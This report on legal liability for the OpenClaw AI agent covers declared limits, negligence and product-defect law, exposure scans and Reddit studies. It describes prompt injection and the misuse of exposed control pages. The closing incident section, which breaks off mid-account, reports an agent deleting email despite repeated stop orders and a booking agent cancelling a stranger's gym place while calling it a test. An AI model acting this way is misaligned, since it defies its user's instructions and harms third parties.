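# Who is responsible when an AI agent is used beyond its stated limits

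## What an AI agent is and how the law assigns responsibility for a product

OpenClaw is a free AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025. By early February 2026, it had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* Early in 2026, Steinberger told CNBC in an email quoted by TechTarget that OpenClaw was a free hobby project that needed careful configuration to be secure and was "not meant for non-technical users."

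Many non-technical users installed it anyway. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* (2026) reports 4.5 million new agents a week and says that many of the people building with the software had never written code. The foundation gave no method for that count, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale.

Steinberger's email to CNBC is an example of declared limits: what a developer says the software is for, who should use it and how it should be set up. Suppose someone outside those limits installs the agent, and it deletes a client's files or sends money to the wrong account. Several people and companies might have to bear the loss:

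- the author, meaning the person, group or foundation that writes and publishes the agent (here Steinberger, and later the foundation)
- a packager, meaning a company that hosts, preinstalls or sells an agent that someone else wrote
- the model provider, meaning the company whose language model the agent calls to decide what to do, such as Anthropic or OpenAI
- the user, meaning the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it tasks
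- a third party, meaning someone harmed by the agent who neither uses it nor agreed to its terms

A packager may declare quite different limits from the author's. Willison (2026) quoted the founder of AI.com, Kris Marszalek, who advertised a version of OpenClaw as "easy to use without any technical skills". (Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name at that point.)

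### How an agent works

OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's machine. It sends text to a separate language model, usually over the internet, and carries out the instructions that come back. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

For Scientific American's *OpenClaw* (2026), the reporter Deni Ellis Béchard set up an agent that used Anthropic's Claude as its model. He forwarded it some voice memos and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it, and saved the transcripts in a document on his desktop. Later he told it to phone him, without explaining how. It set up calling software and called him from a Florida number.

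Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace what happens inside such a program when a user types a request, in their example to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet:

1. The message reaches a component called the gateway, which checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. A scheduled trigger can start the process too, with no message from anyone.
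2. The program assembles a long text for the model. It includes the request, the chat history, stored notes about the user (such as where they live), and descriptions of the available tools and skills.
3. The model returns a response. If the response contains a tool call, for example "fetch the forecast for this city", the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
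4. Step 3 repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds. The program then sends a reply to the user.

In this scheme, a tool is a small executable program that does one thing, such as writing a file, sending an email or running a shell command. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that tells an agent how to do a task. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill is mostly a description in words, though people often take it for a fixed procedure. The model's output determines which tools run, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the text the model reads.

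Safety instructions have the same weakness when they exist only as text for the model. They influence its output but do not enforce anything, and later text can override them. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including OpenClaw, all combined trusted and untrusted material into one text. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if the user had given them.

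The agent can also start work unprompted. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes users whose agent checks their email at six every morning, drafts replies and can send them. A copy of the project's guide *Building a personal assistant with OpenClaw* gives 30 minutes as the default interval at which the agent wakes up. Defaults, which apply unless the user changes a setting, matter a good deal for people who would not know which setting to change.

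### Why acting changes the cost of misuse

A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only when a person acts on it, and that person can notice the mistake first. An agent's user may learn of a mistake only from its result, unless something makes the agent stop first. Two such safeguards are the approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it, and the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach on a computer.

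How much a user could lose depends on what the agent can access. OpenClaw needs account credentials, local files and paid access to a model to work on someone's behalf. Pirch and colleagues note that people already use such agents to control smart home devices and trade stocks. One of Béchard's friends planned to give his agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit, which is a sensible experiment because the card caps what the agent can spend, while a saved bank password does not.

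The loss can also fall on people who did not install the agent. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (OpenClaw, 2026) gives a domestic example in which your brother asks which iPad you bought for your dad, and you tell the agent to find the receipt in your email and send him the answer. If the agent picks the wrong email, your brother might receive somebody's medical letter or an invoice for a client who never agreed to the agent's use. Several real incidents, including deleted mail and malicious skills, also involved wide access and a missing check.

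### OpenClaw from November 2025 to August 2026

Steinberger first released the program as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude, and Anthropic objected on trademark grounds. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The project went viral around then, at one point gaining 25,000 stars in a day. O'Reilly attributes much of this to timing, since none of the parts were new but language models had become good enough to chain tools together and recover from errors.

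An earlier agent, Auto-GPT, had a similar burst of popularity in spring 2023, before users tired of its repetitive loops and running costs. Its published notice described it as "just an experiment" and supplied it "as-is". Users had to assume all risks, including data loss, and cover the developers' costs if their use led to a claim.

On 15 February 2026 Steinberger's move to OpenAI became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would go to a foundation and that OpenAI would keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). On his blog, steipete, Steinberger called OpenClaw his "playground project" and said he next wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". A claimant's lawyer could use that last remark to argue that OpenClaw had needed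 more thought about safety, while a defendant's lawyer could argue that it implies the software was not meant for users like his mother.

OpenClaw's foundation, announced in mid-2026, is an American non-profit with full-time staff. OpenAI is a major donor, though Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The foundation has committed to keeping the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software and disclaims all warranties. When the foundation was announced, large companies were already building on the code. OpenClaw lists NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which installs the agent inside a secured environment, and Microsoft Scout, an agent for businesses.

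Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with simpler installation and a rebuilt browser app. OpenClaw credited 933 contributors, of whom 569 were new. The first use it suggested was watching an inbox for emails from your children's school, which isn't a use aimed only at technical users. The project had shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before this update, so anyone arguing about a particular accident has to establish which version was running and what the developers were telling people at the time.

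### Negligence, product liability and contract

People can already sue over an AI agent under the ordinary rules on careless conduct, defective products and broken promises. The difficulty is in applying those rules to software that a stranger downloads for free.

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on any agreement. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant failed to meet it, that this failure caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the failure and that it is closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless.

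How much care is reasonable? In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the answer as an inequality. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Take an approval prompt before an agent deletes files, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that it costs each user a dollar's worth of time a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $5,000 of work. The expected loss is $5, so leaving the prompt out fails the test. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is 50 cents, and leaving it out passes. Judges seldom have figures this neat and mostly treat the formula as a way of thinking. It applies to users as well as authors: a firm that gives an agent its customer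 records for no good reason may itself be negligent.

Product liability law makes suppliers of defective products pay for the harm those products cause. American courts developed its modern form in the 1960s, largely so that injured people would not have to prove what had happened inside a factory. Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and the supplier is liable even if it was careful. American lawyers divide defects into three kinds.

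A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design, such as a crack in a bottle's neck. Such defects matter less for software because every copy is normally identical, though a corrupted release could qualify. A single bizarre tool call is harder to classify. The program was running as its developers built it, so the dispute will probably shift to whether the design was defective, although one could compare the call to the cracked bottle.

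A design defect is a danger, present in every copy of a product, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided. An agent that runs shell commands outside a sandbox by default is an obvious candidate, if a sandbox would have been practical and would have prevented the harm.

A warning defect is a danger that adequate instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided. Steinberger's statement to CNBC was candid, but someone who installed OpenClaw after watching a video of it may never have seen the statement. Users are more likely to find a warning in the project's own security documents.

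These definitions come from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. The institute writes Restatements to summarise American case law, which differs from state to state, and sometimes to move it in the direction the institute prefers. A Restatement's rule becomes law in a state only when that state's courts or legislature adopt it. Some states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, as this Restatement does, while others still allow a claim that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

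The European Union uses a single test instead of three. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use together. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

A contract claim, by contrast, rests on a promise, so in general only the parties to the agreement can bring it, and the agreement largely fixes what they can recover. A business that pays a packager for a hosted agent has a contract with that packager, which may include a promise about security. Someone who downloads OpenClaw has only the licence, with its disclaimer. The client whose invoice went to the wrong person has no agreement with anyone involved in making the agent, so any claim against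 them would have to be in tort.

In product liability cases, however, American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial loss, as opposed to injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Much of the harm an agent can cause is financial or consists of lost data, which may not count as property. So if the contract disclaims such a loss, the user may be unable to recover it in tort either.

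### The questions a case raises

The answers depend on one another. A court cannot say whether a warning was adequate, for instance, until it knows which danger caused the harm. A dispute over an agent used beyond its declared limits therefore raises questions in roughly this order:

1. What did the developer declare, and how did this user and others actually use the agent?
2. What went wrong: a setting, a malicious skill, a prompt injection, the model's output or an ordinary bug?
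3. Was this foreseeable misuse, that is, a use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected?
4. Did the user receive a warning that was clear and specific enough to act on?
5. Was there a safer design that would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost?
6. Can someone who gives software away be liable for it at all?
7. What does a disclaimer (a statement that the supplier gives no warranty or accepts no liability) take away, and from whom?
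8. If several people were at fault, how should the court divide the loss? Many American states use comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility for a harm by percentages of fault.

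## Comparing what the developer declared with how the agent is used

To decide whether somebody used an agent beyond its limits, a court needs to know what the limits were and how people were using the agent at the time. Both are hard to establish for OpenClaw. Its developers published limits in several places, not always consistently, and nobody has reliable data on how many people use it, let alone what they use it for.

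### Where to look for declared limits

A developer can declare limits in any of these:

- the licence, which sets the terms on which people may copy and use the code
- the documentation, including installation guides and security advice
- the security policy, a file that tells researchers how to report flaws and which reports the maintainers will reject
- public statements by the people in charge, such as interviews, emails and blog posts
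- the defaults, since people reasonably assume that the developers expected them to run the software the way it arrives
- advertising, including slogans and suggestions of what to try first

The licence is the least useful of these for OpenClaw, because an open-source licence like the MIT licence can hardly restrict who uses the software. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source most programmers accept, rules out licences that discriminate against any group of people or any field of work. An author who wants to keep beginners away therefore has to do it somewhere else, in a place the user may never visit. (The licence's disclaimer concerns who pays for harm, which is a separate matter from what the software is for.)

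### What OpenClaw's documents support and exclude

The project has presented itself as a personal assistant from early on. Willison used its version history to trace the title line of the README (the front page of the code repository), which kept the words "Personal AI Assistant" through every name change in January 2026.

The developers give "personal" a technical meaning. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Security*, they support one "trust boundary" per gateway, the component that checks who may talk to the agent. A trust boundary is a group of people who can all safely control the same agent. Ideally, that means one person with one gateway on one machine. The page lists a gateway or agent shared by people who do not trust one another as "not supported".

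An agent has the same permissions whoever is messaging it. Suppose a company puts an agent in its Slack workspace and the agent can open the payroll folder. Any colleague on the list of approved senders can ask for the payroll, and the gateway will check only that this colleague may talk to the agent. Giving each person a separate chat history hides their conversations from each other, but they all still share the agent's permissions.

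The declared limits do not exclude business use. A May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation describes a company-shared agent as acceptable if its users are all within the same trust boundary, such as one team, and use it only for work. The agent should run on a dedicated machine or in a container, with its own accounts, and nobody should sign it in to a personal Google account or password manager. A five-person accounting firm that followed this advice would be within the declared limits, even though Steinberger had told CNBC that OpenClaw was a hobby project.

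The same pages contain other limits that a casual user could easily miss:

- Users should start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.
- They should avoid exposing the gateway directly to the public internet.
- They should load only plugins they explicitly trust, and treat folders of skills as trusted code.
- They should not use older, weaker or smaller models for an agent that can run tools or that reads untrusted content, because such models are more susceptible to prompt injection.

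The May copy also includes the sentence "OpenClaw is both a product and an experiment", followed by a warning that there is no "perfectly secure" setup. The warning helps the developers, but calling OpenClaw a product may not, since a claimant in a product liability case has to show that a product was involved.

#### "Not vulnerabilities by design"

Under this heading, the documentation lists findings that the maintainers usually close without action. These include attacks that use only prompt injection and do not bypass a permission check or sandbox, and complaints that assume hostile users share one machine. Elsewhere on the page, the developers say that running commands without an approval prompt is a deliberate default for a single trusted user.

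Steinberger explained in a post on the OpenClaw blog that the maintainers needed such a written list of expected behaviour to cite when closing invalid security reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Many of the invalid reports described only the agent running commands, which is its intended function.

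That is a sensible way to sort reports, but it doesn't answer the legal question. These maintainers define a vulnerability as a failure to enforce a boundary that the software was supposed to enforce. Software can have a design defect even when it works exactly as its developers planned, so a court could accept every entry on the list and still find the design defective. The list is also good evidence that the developers knew about prompt injection.

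#### The security policy

An early copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, preserved on a mirror site, puts three things out of scope: public internet exposure, prompt injection attacks, and "Using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to". A mirrored copy from release 2026.2.21 keeps the exclusions for internet exposure and for uses the documentation advises against. Anyone relying on the exact wording in a lawsuit would want the version that was in the official repository on the date of the accident.

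The exclusion for uses the documentation advises against covers every recommendation on every page, including the one about small models, and it changes whenever somebody edits the documentation. For security researchers, "out of scope" means only that the maintainers will not treat reports about these uses as flaws. It does not prohibit anyone from using the software that way, and an ordinary user has little reason to open a file about reporting bugs.

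#### Where the documents conflict

OpenClaw states on the trust page for its project-wide security programme that "Nothing is out of scope." This can be reconciled with the security policy, though most readers would not work out how. The trust page is about which components the project will review (the apps, the skill marketplace and so on), and the policy is about which kinds of report it will accept.

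The trust page and the documentation also conflict on the agent's default settings, and this conflict is harder to explain. According to the trust page, the agent by default refuses commands that are not on an approved list and asks the user about them, but according to the documentation, it runs commands without asking by default. These descriptions cannot both be true of the same version with the same setup. The trust page's description appears under "Secure by Default", but Steinberger wrote in his blog post that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default."

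Courts tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. These pages are not contracts, but a developer who published both a strict and a reassuring account of the same software will probably have trouble holding a user to the strict one.

### Statements and features that invited wider use

The project's public message broadened over 2026. On its blog, OpenClaw describes the foundation's mission as bringing "personal AI to everyone". After version 2.0 simplified the setup in August, the project announced a new macOS installer to get people from download to a working agent faster. Other posts introduce:

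- a man called PJ, from a family pest control business in Ocala, Florida, who helps local companies get started with OpenClaw and learn to run it on their own
- OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for managing agents "in sensitive environments"
- OpenClaw Multiplayer, which the project presents as a way to break down silos in work with agents
- a long-lived release channel and a maturity scorecard, meant to help people choose features for "critical workloads"

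The project made these statements itself, so the foundation cannot attribute them to an overenthusiastic packager. The one about multiplayer is the most relevant to the one-trusted-person rule. Multiplayer is consistent with that rule if each person gets a separate agent with separate credentials. But if several people steer one agent with shared permissions, the project is promoting an arrangement close to the one its documentation advises caution about.

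The maintainers have also welcomed people who cannot program. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, said in a video interview accompanying GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that a good proportion of the first-time code contributions they accepted came from non-developers, "just people that have a specific problem and a need." These contributors had an agent write the change and then finished it with a maintainer's help. Steinberger said in the same interview that it was hard to make the default safe enough while keeping the agent convenient. Users had complained about tighter restrictions on what the agent could reach.

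In his blog post on security, he states the limit plainly: OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent". But he also wrote that companies now run it in production, and that the project had added protections against multi-user threats for them. One heading is "Built for Production". After this, it would be hard to argue that business use surprised the project's developers.

Outsiders also warned about OpenClaw. In Fortune, Goldman (2026) called it a hobbyist experiment and reported the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer's advice that the average user might want to stay away from it for now. A court might consider that article when deciding what a user should have known, but the warning isn't a limit that the developer declared, and the foundation can't claim credit for it.

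### Which statements fix a product's purpose in law

Some laws define whose words count. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, defines "intended purpose" in Article 3(12) as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the information the provider supplies in the instructions for use, in "promotional or sales materials and statements", and in the technical documentation. (A provider, roughly, is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.)

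A suggestion on OpenClaw's website counts along with the security page, so the provider cannot limit the intended purpose to what the security page allows. A private remark, such as Steinberger's email to CNBC, may not count. The email was not a sales pitch, and it is unclear whether "promotional or sales" describes only the materials or the statements too.

The purpose matters because the Act attaches its heaviest duties to particular uses, such as ranking job applicants. Neither OpenClaw's security pages nor its blog announcements present it as a recruitment tool. If an employer uses it to screen CVs anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. A packager who sells "the OpenClaw recruiter" has set that purpose itself. The Act also exempts much free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it for a regulated use, so the definition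 may well apply to a packager before it applies to the foundation.

The United States has no general definition of this kind for AI, but its rule on medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, is a useful comparison. Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and sellers have long tried to avoid regulation by printing "not for medical use" on the box. The rule therefore bases intended use on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from their advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution. They can even infer it from the seller's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose.

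Under an exception stated in the rule since 2021, a firm does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way, though this knowledge is still evidence of intent.

| Evidence of purpose | EU AI Act, Article 3(12) | US device rule, 21 CFR 801.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labelling | counts | counts |
| Advertising | counts | counts |
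| Other statements by the supplier | unclear if unconnected with promotion | count |
| Design of the product | not listed | counts |
| Use that the supplier knows about | not listed | counts, with the exception for doctors |

If a company sold a preconfigured OpenClaw that read a patient's glucose monitor and recommended insulin doses, its advertising could make the product a medical device under the US rule, even with a disclaimer. The same rule requires a distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's to supply adequate labelling for that use. AI.com is in a similar position to such a distributor, because it advertised OpenClaw to people its author had ruled out as users.

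The device rule does not apply to an agent that sorts email, but it shows how an American regulator reasons when a supplier's disclaimers conflict with its conduct. A judge could find that reasoning persuasive. Neither rule decides a claim for damages. In product liability, the argument starts with the product's intended purpose, but a supplier can also be responsible for foreseeable misuse.

### Counting agents exposed to the internet

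Internet scans provide the best numbers on exposing OpenClaw's gateway to the internet, a use that the security policy puts out of scope. The gateway has a control page that the user opens in a browser, normally on port 18789 (a port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections). If the gateway accepts outside connections, a scanning company can find the page by contacting addresses across the internet and recording which ones respond.

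Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The security rating firm SecurityScorecard published its own scan on 9 February. It found control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, and the number of instances passed 40,000 during the research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the number at 40,214.

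*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's figure later reached 135,000. CyberDesserts then searched Censys data on 31 March and found 63,070.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
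| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | addresses with an exposed control panel | 28,663 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | exposed instances | 40,214 |
| February, peak | SecurityScorecard | exposed instances | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts | software identified as OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |

Later reports gave figures as high as 500,000. Readers can't usefully compare such a figure with the others without knowing the query, the date and the rule for removing duplicates.

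Part of the spread is real change, since the software was growing very fast in January and February. The rest comes from method:

- The January search used the project's two earlier names. It had become OpenClaw the day before, so an installation whose control page already carried the new name would have gone uncounted.
- The March search covered four specific ports. If someone had put the control page behind an ordinary web server, the January search could have found it and the March search would have missed it.
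- One address can host several instances, which is presumably why SecurityScorecard had 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses.
- Some tools count only programs that announce their own name. Others recognise software from details of its response, such as headers and certificates. CyberDesserts found that the choice can change the result by a factor of 1,000.

This makes trends hard to measure. CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with the 63,070 from Censys and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53 percent in six weeks. Censys's own counts would suggest that it had nearly tripled since January. Neither comparison is reliable, because the first mixes two companies' methods and the second mixes two queries. Exposure may well have fallen after the bad publicity in February, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

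The reported share of vulnerable machines also needs to be read with care. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine from elsewhere. Both news reports also state that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable. But 12,812 is about 45 percent of the addresses and 32 percent of the 40,214 instances, so the 63 percent figure must use a different total or a wider definition of "vulnerable".

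Censys found that most of the exposed instances it could reach still required a token, a kind of password, before showing anything. A visible login page is a risk, especially on an outdated version, but it doesn't necessarily let a stranger use the agent behind it. A closed port also doesn't prove that an installation is harmless. CyberDesserts noted database software on thousands of the machines it counted, but could not tell whether the databases held live data or were empty.

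The scans also miss most people who run OpenClaw at home. Datawhale, a Chinese group that publishes programming tutorials, explains that a home computer usually sits behind a router that blocks outside connections, unless the user has set up forwarding or a tunnel. The counts therefore heavily overrepresent rented cloud servers. They show that at least tens of thousands of installations crossed one declared limit, and that anyone following the news knew this by early February, but not how many people use OpenClaw or who they are.

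### Whether the default caused the exposure

It matters a great deal whether users exposed the agent by changing a setting or it was exposed by default, and the sources disagree. In its January report, Censys said that OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own machine by default, and that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Nine days later, according to SiliconANGLE, SecurityScorecard reported that the control interface accepted connections on all of the machine's networks by default. By May, OpenClaw's documentation described the gateway as "local/loopback first", loopback being the address a computer uses to connect to itself.

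The better evidence suggests that an ordinary installation was local in the versions current at the end of January and in May. There is no sign that the developers switched the default in early February and then switched it back. More likely, SecurityScorecard was describing installations in containers or on hosted images. A program that accepts connections only from inside its own container can't be reached from outside, so people who prepare containers often set it to accept connections from anywhere. SecurityScorecard also found the exposed machines concentrated at large cloud and hosting providers, and inferred that people were copying insecure setups on a large scale.

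If that is right, many of these users rented a server on which the packager had already chosen exposure for them, so a claim might be better made against the packager.

The code for each release is public, so in an individual case an expert can look up the default value of `gateway.bind` for the version that was running. The setting is in the user's configuration file, so the expert can also check whether the installer, a packager or the user had changed it.

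### China: subsidies and restrictions

Roughly half of the instances in the March count were on the servers of three Chinese companies: about 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, date the surge in Chinese adoption to the first three weeks of March. Traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose by 1,436 percent in a month, and Chinese media called the surge the "lobster craze" after the project's mascot. The repository's stars rose from about 251,000 on 3 March to 335,000 on 24 March, though a star takes only one click and shows interest rather than installation.

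CyberDesserts summarises press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and of subsidies from the Shenzhen and Wuxi local governments for companies building on OpenClaw. A person who gets the software at such an event may have it working within an hour without opening the documentation.

According to Bloomberg, as cited by CyberDesserts, Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices on 11 March. They also told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. The measures extended to personal phones connected to company networks.

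These limits came from the state, so they do not alter what Steinberger's project had declared, but they do affect the position of a user who ignored them. A clerk at a state enterprise who installed OpenClaw on an office computer on 12 March was breaking an official instruction, which is stronger evidence of fault than neglecting a recommendation on a web page. The March scan can't show whether people obeyed the limits, because they applied to office computers and phones and the scan found mostly rented cloud servers.

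### What users wrote about their own use

Two studies of online posts come closer to actual behaviour. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They used a language model to keep only first-person accounts of using or trying to use the agent. A model then labelled each account with the value at stake for the writer (such as privacy or affordability), whether the agent had met that value, the part of the agent involved, and any result the writer described. These steps left 73,093 posts and comments.

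The most common values were autonomy, at 19.9 percent, and dependability, at 19.8 percent. Across the whole sample, the agent met the value in 54.6 percent of cases. It did so most often where people wrote about what it could do on its own (77.3 percent) and least often where they wrote about who could use it (42.8 percent). Many of the cases in this last group concerned installation and login. One person asked for "Openclaw for non-techie" before installing anything, and another had finished the installation and still found it "annoying as hell".

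Some of the posts can be compared directly with the declared limits. OpenClaw's developers advise starting with narrow access, but Ma and colleagues found people who kept widening it. A user with no coding knowledge wanted the agent to open programs, search the web and work autonomously. Another was arranging a phone number for the agent and a debit card "with access to capital." The developers also warn against using small models for agents that can run tools, but some users switched to free or small ones, often to save money. One was about to replace a small Qwen model with Gemma, another model that people can run on their own computers. It is unclear from the post whether this went against the advice, because that depends on what the agent could access.

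Few posts described actual harm. Of the 44,767 posts that described a result, only 1,026 were about exposure to risk, and most of these described access the writer had granted, with no damage so far. This is mildly reassuring, but harm may be underreported, since a person whose client's data leaked has good reasons not to post about it.

The researchers acknowledge that their numbers have limits. The numbers count posts, so one talkative user can appear many times. Reddit users in the first months were early adopters. The researchers checked the model's labels on the same 400 posts they had used to write the labelling rules, which probably overstates its accuracy. The data also end four months before version 2.0 made setup easier, so they don't cover the people it attracted.

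*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers only security problems. The study began with more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums, published between January and July 2026. Two language models both classified 1,218 of the posts as relevant, and human reviewers kept 162 of those. The study also collected 358 reports labelled as security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180. It then sorted the problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

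This produced 521 instances of weakness. Access problems, such as exposed gateways and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3 percent, leaks of sensitive information 18.4 percent, and failures to separate untrusted content from instructions 16.7 percent. One user reported that after they connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers did not test whether each reported weakness was real or exploitable.

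Of the 543 pieces of security advice collected from the replies, the most common was to restrict access (27 percent), followed by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer (17 percent). This advice is close to the documentation's recommendations, so at least some users knew the limits and were passing them on, often to people who had already posted about a problem.

Dividing 162 by 25,000 doesn't give a rate of security trouble, because most people with a problem never post, and the filter may have missed some who did. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no relevant ones, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Across some 24,000 rejected posts, that would mean up to about 360 missed reports, more than twice the number they kept. They rightly describe their counts as lower bounds.

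Neither study measured how many users lack technical skill, which matters because of Steinberger's email to CNBC. The foundation's remarks about builders who had never written code, Koc's non-developers and the posts on Reddit are all evidence that such users exist. Li and colleagues attribute much of the early growth to people being able to install OpenClaw without programming knowledge, but they offer no user survey to support this. Estimating the percentage of users who lack technical skill would require surveying a representative sample, which is difficult because people can download the software without registering.

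The evidence about a single user is usually much better. OpenClaw stores session transcripts and its configuration file on the machine's disk. Unless somebody has deleted them, an investigator can read what the user asked for and check who was allowed to message the agent and which settings were in force.

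## Tracing what went wrong in known incidents

Most of the OpenClaw incidents that made the news in 2026 have no published transcript or configuration file. The public has only press reports, blog posts and screenshots, usually from the agent's owner. This evidence is limited, but it is enough to show that agents cause harm in different ways and that user misuse explains only some of them.

### How to read an incident

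It helps to ask the same questions about each incident:

1. Which declared limit did someone cross, if any, and was that person the user, a packager or somebody else?
2. What does the software do by default?
3. What did the user ask for, and what did the agent do beyond that?
4. Who suffered harm, and how much?
5. Who says so, and can anyone else confirm it?

A user can exceed an agent's limits without the agent exceeding its instructions, and the reverse can also happen. Users exceed the limits when they use the agent in a way its developer advised against. An agent exceeds its instructions when it takes an action that the user did not ask for and the task did not require.

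If the user kept to the agent's stated limits, the developer will struggle to argue misuse. If the agent did something nobody had asked for, the user has a stronger defence against a charge of carelessness, but not a complete one, because a careful person might never have given the agent so much access.

Opening the agent's control page to the internet is a clear example of exceeding the limits. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, warned that a stranger could use a badly configured page to read every password and key the agent used, pose as the user to the user's contacts, and copy out data in a way that looked like normal traffic (Krebs on Security, 2026). In such a case the agent may follow its user's instructions throughout. The fault lies with whoever exposed the page, who may be a packager.

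If the documentation is right that OpenClaw runs commands without an approval prompt by default, nothing in the program would have made the agent ask first unless the user had changed that setting.

(Break-ins by AI laboratories' own agents during security tests are a separate matter, since they did not involve a user misusing a product.)

### When the agent did something nobody had asked for

#### The deleted email

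In February 2026 a user asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, which Willison quotes, she added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting email anyway. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals, while the agent kept running commands.

She traced the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a shorter version. Her inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the shorter version left out her original instruction.

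Claw Times, a news site about OpenClaw, identifies her as an alignment director at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). It reports that the agent misinterpreted her instruction and that she nearly lost her entire inbox. By her own account, the agent lost the instruction. The difference matters for liability because a misinterpreted instruction suggests a fault in the model, which points to the model provider, while a lost one suggests a fault in how the program manages the conversation, which is the work of the program's author. The two faults can overlap, because a program may use the model to write the shorter version of the conversation.

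She seems to have stayed well within the declared limits. She was technically skilled and had followed the documentation's advice to start small, first trying the same request on a test inbox, where it worked. Her test could not reveal a failure that occurs only with a large inbox.

#### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew, who had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes for him. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the main part of the report. The agent told Andrew that it had found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, so he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place, described this as a test, and told Andrew that he was now third.

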